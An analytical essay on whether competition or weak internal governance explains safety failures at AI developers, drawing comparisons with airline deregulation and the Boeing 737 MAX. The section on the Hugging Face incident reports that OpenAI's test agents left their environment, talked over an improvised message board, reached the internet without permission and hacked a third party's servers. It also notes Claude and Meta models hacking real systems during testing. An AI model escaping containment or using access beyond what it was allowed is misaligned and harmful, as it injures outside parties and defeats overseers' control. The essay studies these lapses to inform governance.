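Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think the collective action problem is real and that Anthropic was never likely to pause anyway. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise, pause and fall behind; keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little risk even when that was false; or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

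They still worry that a report admitting to high risk while justifying a release will get less attention than a pause by a leading company, which would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved governments to act. They also worry that other companies may copy the retreat without copying the new reports.

Their criticism that best separates competition from failures of internal governance is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own with little disadvantage to itself. It could have required the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, or guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Competition can explain why a company won't promise a pause that might last for years, but not why it doesn't require a board vote that might take a few days. It is less clear whether competition explains the lack of a staffing guarantee,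 since good researchers are scarce and every rival wants them.

The new goals have produced some work even though they are not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for finding ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system's results with those of outside researchers who had earned rewards for the same task, and declared the goal met on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the goal would not have delayed any model.

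Anthropic has also come to support rules that would slow every developer. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own argument implied. But in September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. In November he proposed legislation that would require outside testing and limit the speed of development. This fits the competition explanation well, since a company trapped by competition should want rules that also bind its rivals. However, a leading company might also like a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up.

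### OpenAI's competitor clause

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has let the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with highly dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

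This clause is closer to Anthropic's old policy than to its new one, because OpenAI stays careful until it has evidence that a rival is not. Two companies with such a clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely, since neither may go below the other's level. But a third company without the clause could lead both to weaken theirs, and if it had almost no safeguards, staying above its level would mean very little.

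The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose five companies each add a 1% chance of catastrophe by relaxing their safeguards. Each can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they add almost 5%. This is the shared hazard in Gan's model.

A competitor clause is evidence that a company expects competition to matter, but not that competition has already lowered its standards. A company that wanted to release a model anyway could also use the clause as an excuse. OpenAI's duty to announce any change is therefore the most valuable part, because it lets outsiders check whether the rival was less careful.

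### How testing time shrank

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees later told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

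Months of testing delay a launch, so competition is a plausible reason for cutting them, and the date of the GPT-4o launch also suggests this. But the employees also said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Competition from Google could make an early launch more attractive, but OpenAI could still move the date if the tests needed longer, provided someone inside the company had the authority and the will to do it.

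Testing can also fall short in ways that are easy to fix. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. It judged that the risk from these gaps was low. The omissions look more like an oversight than a response to rivals, though hurry may have contributed. Anthropic also found that testing every three months had forced its staff to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, so it extended the interval to six months. This gave each round more time but allowed a model to improve for longer between rounds.

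By 2026, Anthropic's policy set deadlines for documents but no minimum time for testing. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. If it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising them. When the policy requires outside review, the reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report and may finish after the board has seen it.

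The US government wanted the delay before GPT-5.6's public release in 2026, so the delay is not evidence that OpenAI chose to test for longer.

Fast development can also make careful tests less useful, even if nobody shortens them. If a thorough study takes six months and a developer has a better model every three, the tested model will be two generations old when the results arrive. The developer would have to slow down or find a faster test to understand the dangers of its newest model as well as it did before development sped up.

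### A developer that slowed down alone

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

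Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause does not stop the company's own staff from using a model. To partly address this, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that could make future models more capable.

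The training delay is the most informative of these measures. Customers notice when a company holds back a finished model, but they probably would not have noticed a late start to training, so Anthropic could have skipped the delay without embarrassment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it.

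In Gan's model, when three companies are racing, a six-week delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least about 11% of the danger. Either Anthropic expected the extra security and alignment work to make a big difference, or it gave more weight to the danger than the companies in the model do. The decision is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the race argument, in which competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

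In February, Anthropic refused to promise that it would slow down alone, but by November it was doing so. These positions are consistent, because a company can more easily accept a six-week delay once it knows what it stands to lose than promise a pause of any length in advance. But the delay narrows the argument Anthropic made in February. Competition may deter a company from binding itself, or from pausing for a year, and still leave it room to delay for several weeks.

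The delay may have been easier for Anthropic than for its rivals because its models were among the strongest available. The decision, like the one to hold back Mythos, could therefore reflect either Anthropic's competitive position or its better governance. A similar delay by a developer that was behind would be stronger evidence of good governance.

Amodei also stood to gain from the announcement. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier and faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares then rose on news of the paused release. One rise in the share price is weak evidence of how investors view caution, since buyers may have taken the pause as a sign that the next model was very powerful. Still, the argument about amoral drift would lead one to expect investors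 to punish caution, and here they did not.

### Leading for the sake of safety

Anthropic's founders have long argued that a careful company can do more good at the front of the race than outside it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this idea a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its good practices to compete for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

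He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race too, as well as to follow its example. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practice "woefully inadequate", so on his view the gain from copying it is small. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

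The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how sincere concern for safety could make a race more dangerous. A company that thinks its rivals are reckless has good reason to fear their success, even if it cares nothing about money. This fear is called enmity in the model. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because each company has decided that only it can be trusted. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and the probability of disaster rises from 40% to 67%, even though no company is greedy or badly run and all of them want to prevent a disaster.

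In the example, the companies differ only in capability. If one of them is much more careful than the others, it could reduce the danger by winning, and Anthropic's better grades are some evidence of such a difference. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one. This belief also weakens internal checks, because when a safety team asks for a delay, executives can answer that the delay would itself be dangerous.

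Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree less about whether a company has to lead to influence others. Amodei accepts that a company that is behind has less power to start a race to the top, but thinks it still can. The history of safety frameworks suggests that this can work quite well. Within months of Anthropic publishing the first framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. At the time, other developers were trying to match OpenAI's GPT-4, not Anthropic's Claude.

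## Ignored warnings, boards and safety staff at AI developers

Most of the public evidence of internal failure at AI developers concerns OpenAI. Many of its current and former staff have talked to reporters, and some of its leaders have testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by its co-founder Elon Musk. Other developers may have similar problems that nobody has made public.

### The Hugging Face incident

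In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, its agents left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until July 20, about a week after the attack peaked.

Staff had noticed parts of the problem much earlier. The timeline combines OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with details from its technical report, as covered by Axios in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

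| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The news did not reach the people who led the security response in July |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
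| July 4–5 | An internal software service failing under heavy agent activity | Security staff fixed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and traced the attack to its own agents the next day |

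The people who led the July 5 response repaired the software without knowing that agents had been using it to communicate. Competition is a poor explanation for that failure, because telling them what a colleague had seen in May might have taken one email. Competition could have mattered more on June 27, when responders knew about the message board and let the test continue. Stopping the test would have taken time, though the responders may also have misjudged the danger.

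Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, points out that each team saw a different kind of problem. A researcher might see odd behaviour in a transcript where an engineer saw a failing service. Singh also compares the decision to resume testing with the normalization of deviance at NASA. That comparison fits the June decision better than the July repair, because the people who led the repair did not know about the message board and so could not have got used to it.

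OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some of the missed signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". Outside investigators cannot settle the matter. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, examined the incident at OpenAI's request, but only for July 7 to 13, and their agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated itself.

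### Two employees and a release schedule

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees told the newspaper that the company added no security measures.

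This is similar to the earlier example of a tester who can report a risk but has no say over the release date, except that OpenAI had strong rivals. Its schedule might have been a response to Google or Anthropic, but it could also have come from a promise to investors or the executives' own ambitions.

Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, described a lab that grew very fast and cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its infrastructure, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a newspaper report. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every security report seriously.

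Two details make it harder to blame the release date alone. The model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch date depended on it directly. OpenAI also already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company later found that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Extending the existing system to these tests would have taken computing power and some engineering time.

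OpenAI left some safeguards off because it wanted to know what its models could do, and testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. When OpenAI reran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But the need to see a model's full abilities is a weak reason not to monitor it, because staff can usually monitor a test without making the model less willing to attempt the task.

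After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training, put its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted those delays in August while facing the same rivals as before, so it could probably have accepted the much shorter delay needed to extend monitoring in the spring. But the scandal had changed its incentives. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had told it to preserve documents.

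OpenAI's reforms deal mostly with internal failures. The company promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA's managers did the opposite, expecting engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger. Singh would go further than OpenAI and let a safety team refuse permission to restart.

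### The same gap at other developers

At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies had often undergone little safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan and his colleague Sam Manning spent most of the briefing on existing problems. Chan said missing safeguards may have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name one.

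Anthropic has confirmed that its Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and filters that protect the public versions. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models hacked real systems before release.

The developer with the best governance grade had therefore left the same kind of gap as OpenAI. This counts against the governance explanation if better boards and trusts are supposed to produce better precautions. Pressure on every developer could explain the gap, or a risk they all overlooked. The industry had built most of its safeguards for customers, and many people may not have expected an unreleased model to attack a third party's servers. OpenAI's executives had less excuse for overlooking that risk after the employees' emails.

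### Older complaints about security

Complaints about security at OpenAI began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Staff worried that foreign governments could steal the company's technology fairly easily. Anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, under separate controls.

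Some of the staff came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Researchers work more slowly when security rules require them to get permission to read each other's code.

But competition also gives a company a reason to guard its secrets, because a rival that steals a method can catch up at almost no cost. A developer focused only on winning might therefore invest a lot in security. Weak security is easier to explain if executives notice each day of delay but overlook a theft that might happen next year. That is poor judgement about risk, although a race makes it more tempting. The complaints predate the commercial race that ChatGPT set off, so that race did not start the problem, though it may have prolonged it.

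Staff at other companies blame the race too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, warned about it when he left, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Such insiders are good witnesses to what their companies did but may be less reliable about why, because executives who want to move fast can always cite competition, whatever their reason.

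### Three dismissed safety researchers

In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed about a week earlier published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Their letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it.

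OpenAI denied that its dismissal of three safety researchers had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as citing a "breach of trust" and violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI did not describe the violations in detail.

The letter answers some of the accusations:

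- Korbak believes he followed the policies that existed at the time, which the company was still developing during the investigation. He was told that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni was working with other developers on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
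- Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

All three deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

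Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. If the researchers broke a clear rule, the case is poor evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other staff if they don't know what is allowed. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Writing these rules would not delay any model, so competition doesn't explain why they are missing, though events may have moved too fast for OpenAI to write them.

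Competition explains why OpenAI would be nervous, since a researcher who discusses unreleased models with people at other companies could give away valuable information. But Balesni's project was the kind of cooperation developers would need to escape a race. If companies treat such contact as a risk to their secrets, they will find it harder to learn whether their rivals are being careful.

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the company had formally warned him for sharing with the board a memo about weak security, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. If his account is accurate, the company punished an employee for giving directors information they needed to do their job, something competition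 gives a company little reason to do. In late October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### What the board knew in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board. So did Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had also voted to remove him but changed his mind.

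Some of the directors' complaints concerned safety reviews. *The Optimist* (2025), by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in late 2022 at which Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a long board meeting, and the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

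Microsoft was trying to beat Google in internet search. Competition could therefore explain why it skipped the approval, but not why the directors heard about it in a hallway, because telling them would not have slowed the test. Toner has also said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had clashed with Toner, a director, over a research paper she co-wrote that implicitly criticised the company, Fortune (2024) reported. The paper praised Anthropic for holding back a model so as not to encourage other developers to cut corners. Toner had therefore publicly raised a concern about competition between developers, and Altman objected to her doing so.

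Later evidence from Musk's lawsuit suggests the board handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people involved. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

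The deposition supports the governance explanation whether or not Altman deserved to be removed, because directors had to rely on a private memo from two executives to learn how the company was run, and then acted on it with little checking. But the dispute was only partly about safety. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that OpenAI's new directors rejected the former board members' claim that safety concerns had made the removal necessary. The outside review the new directors relied on also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

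Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, already had doubts about the company, and the loss of the safety-minded directors confirmed them. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AI risks was appropriate to publish. In May 2024, OpenAI put Altman on the board's new safety committee (Fortune, 2024), so the committee included the executive whose decisions it was supposed to examine. He left the committee that September.

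### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than they are. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never came close to providing the share it had promised. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month Leike resigned.

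Competition explains this case better than most of the others, because OpenAI's Superalignment team needed the same scarce chips as the company's next products. But OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, not a fifth of what it would buy later. If its computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total, so the promise should have become easier to keep as the company expanded.

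OpenAI also published no yearly minimum for the team's computing power and named nobody outside management who could enforce the promise. The team had to ask for computing power from executives who also wanted it for products. With a fixed yearly amount, a chief executive under pressure from Google might still have cut the team's share, but would have had to break the promise openly.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike publicly in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They wrote that they weren't sure when future systems would meet the company's safety standard, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Two years later, OpenAI's executives reportedly told the employees worried about monitoring that testing had to be done quickly so the models could come out on time.

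### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Vox reported in May 2024 that employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and that the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose what was probably a large sum.

Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. OpenAI maintained that it had never taken anyone's earned equity, and it released former employees from the agreements.

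Competition is a weak explanation for bans on criticizing a former employer. Companies need confidentiality agreements to keep trade secrets from rivals, but a ban on criticism also covers opinions and public facts. A monopolist would have much the same reason to want one, since criticism can attract regulators and put off investors. Anthropic also put such terms in some severance agreements, but dropped them in 2024.

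If these agreements stop people with most of their savings in a company's shares from criticising it, outsiders will hear about fewer failures than occurred, and the companies with the strictest agreements may look the best. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that they gave few details of the dangers. Fear of breaking the agreements could be one reason, but the lack of detail leaves outsiders with little to check.

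### Late documents at Google and xAI

In July 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new models. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, but did not publish the model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google said it had waited because the model was still experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul, which Google denied.

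Competition may explain why Google released the model early, but it is a poor reason for publishing the card late. If the tests were finished, writing a few pages about them would hardly have delayed a company of Google's size. If they were not, Google gave the public a model it was still testing. By calling the model "experimental", Google could treat a public release as if it were not really a release. An internal rule requiring a card before anyone outside the company used a model could have prevented this.

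xAI was later still. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a safety report, and published one about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI did the slow part of the work before the launch and left out the quick part.

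xAI had started years after OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it had more reason than either to hurry. Yet its rivals usually managed to publish such documents at launch. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has warned about dangerous AI for longer than most executives and could have ordered his staff to publish the results. A late report also has an advantage for any company, with or without rivals: customers are already using the model by the time critics can read about its faults.

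### Meta's approved chatbot rules

Meta's safety review failed to stop internal rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved the rules, which Reuters revealed in August 2025. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called its examples of such conversations mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

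The case concerns harm from an ordinary product, not the extreme risks that safety frameworks cover. But it is unusually useful for comparing competition and weak internal governance as explanations, because deleting the passages required no computing power and delayed no model. Competition for users may explain why Meta wanted more engaging chatbots, but not why the people whose job was to object to such rules approved them.

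## What aviation shows

Researchers can compare the safety of American airlines before and after competition increased, but they cannot do the same for the leading AI developers, which have always had rivals. Until 1978, a federal agency decided which routes each airline could fly and what it could charge. Congress then let airlines set their own fares and enter each other's markets, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its authority over safety. If competition weakens safety practice, flying should have become more dangerous after the change, or at least become safer more slowly.

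### Accident rates after deregulation

In *Fear of Flying?*, Nancy Rose (1991) reports that US airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, whereas skimping on maintenance should have made them more common. Airlines did leave engines longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

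Safety had been improving for decades, so some of the improvement after deregulation would have happened anyway. Rose found no break in the trend. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, also found no break using data up to 1996, but then extended the 1960–78 trend forward and found that the accident rate had levelled off around 1980, well above what that trend predicted. Savage doubts that deregulation was to blame. Jets and better air traffic control had produced the big gains of the 1960s, and nothing comparable followed.

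In *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) studied more years of data and reached a more worrying conclusion, that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. This is compatible with Rose's figure if the rate fell steeply until about 1980 and then rose slowly.

Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air each year, mostly because small commuter planes replaced jets on quiet routes. He attributes only about four a year to inexperienced new airlines and airlines in financial trouble, the groups most likely to skimp on safety under competition. But he also estimates that cheaper fares prevented 200 to 300 road deaths each year by leading people to fly instead of drive.

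Competition may have done so little harm partly because every airline still had to meet the FAA's rules. But the FAA enforced them badly. It had four inspectors per airline in 1978 and 1.5 in 1985, and it admitted that it had mostly left routine inspections undone. Savage suspects the country was lucky. He also suggests that safety is partly a stock, since an airline with experienced pilots and well-kept planes can cut training for years before it has more accidents. In that case, a company's current accident record would be a poor guide to its current practice, as in Rasmussen's account of slow drift towards an accident.

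### Profits, boards and accidents

Competition can also affect safety by squeezing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model is

expected accidents = flights × *e*^(*bm* + other factors)

where *m* is the airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year because a crash reduces profits in the year it happens. The other factors include the length of flights, the airline's experience and the calendar year.

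Rose's estimate of *b* was −0.97, so when an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its accident rate the next year was about 7% lower. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is uncertain, with significance only at the 10% level, but the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This counts against the idea that the link exists only because badly managed airlines have both lower profits and more accidents, although an airline's management can also get worse over time.

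Profits affected safety mainly at smaller airlines. Among the smallest, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. At the largest airlines, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that these airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may have watched them more closely. The leading AI developers also find it easy to raise money, but they have no equivalent of the FAA.

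An airline can have a thin profit margin for reasons other than competition. Savage points out that three quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, and that the richer airlines of the 1960s may have bought safer jets sooner. According to his university, BYU, Peter Madsen later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, and less likely the further it was from the target in either direction. This looks more like the effect of production pressure than of competition.

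Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, directly tested whether competition affects safety, using 850 accidents and incidents from 1995 to 2018. More people were hurt per event when the market was more competitive. The estimate is hard to believe because it implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in competition multiplies injuries by more than five. His index of competition also barely moved, ranging from 8,749 to 9,277 on a scale that ends at 10,000. Deaths on US airlines fell by about 95% over roughly the same two decades.

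The evidence on governance is no stronger. In *Flying safe*, Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker studied airlines in seventy countries from 1990 to 2016, adjusting for their finances. Airlines had more accidents if their directors had fewer qualifications or sat on many other boards. But their main result, taken literally, is that one more qualification per director goes with 86% fewer accidents, which is too large an effect to be believable. They also had to use revenue as a proxy for the number of flights, so they may have confused large airlines with badly governed ones. Before any adjustment, airlines that had accidents had slightly more independent directors on their boards than airlines that had none.

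### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. A Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Much of what the public knows about the causes comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

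In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, which would have taken years longer than updating an existing one. Then American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, decided to buy the neo. Within weeks Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967.

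The new engines were too big to fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly, and it did so on both flights.

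Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required such training. As in New York's emissions tests, competition led the seller to try to provide the lighter requirement that the customer wanted.

Other facts in the committee's report are harder to blame on Airbus:

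- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA.
- The programme's chief project engineer approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016. He later told investigators that he had not known it relied on one sensor.
- In a 2016 survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.
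- In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Investigators did not trace either crash to the factory, but the warning went unheeded all the same.

Boeing knew how to avoid relying on a single sensor. The MAX already carried two of these sensors, and the MCAS on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker compared two. Using both on the MAX would have added little to the cost of parts, though Boeing might have had to explain to regulators what happened when the two disagreed. Adding a paragraph about MCAS to the pilots' manual would have cost even less, but Boeing feared it would lead to a training requirement. Competition therefore explains Boeing's motive to keep quiet about MCAS, but not why the chief project engineer was unaware of the risk, since he could not weigh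 it against the schedule without knowing about it.

### A board without a safety committee

Boeing's directors had committees for audit, finance and pay, but none for the safety of its planes. Shareholders sued them, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case go ahead (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). According to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, the court decided that shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board set up no way to oversee safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second.

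At that stage a court assumes that the shareholders' account is true, so the ruling did not prove it. The directors' insurers settled for $237.5 million before trial. Nobody disputes that the committee was missing, however, and competition is a very poor explanation for its absence, because a few directors meeting regularly to discuss safety would not have delayed the MAX unless they found something wrong.

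Boeing created a safety committee in 2019. On January 5, 2024, shortly after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of the nearly new MAX at about 16,000 feet. Everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets. Because nobody had recorded the job, nobody checked that the bolts were put back.

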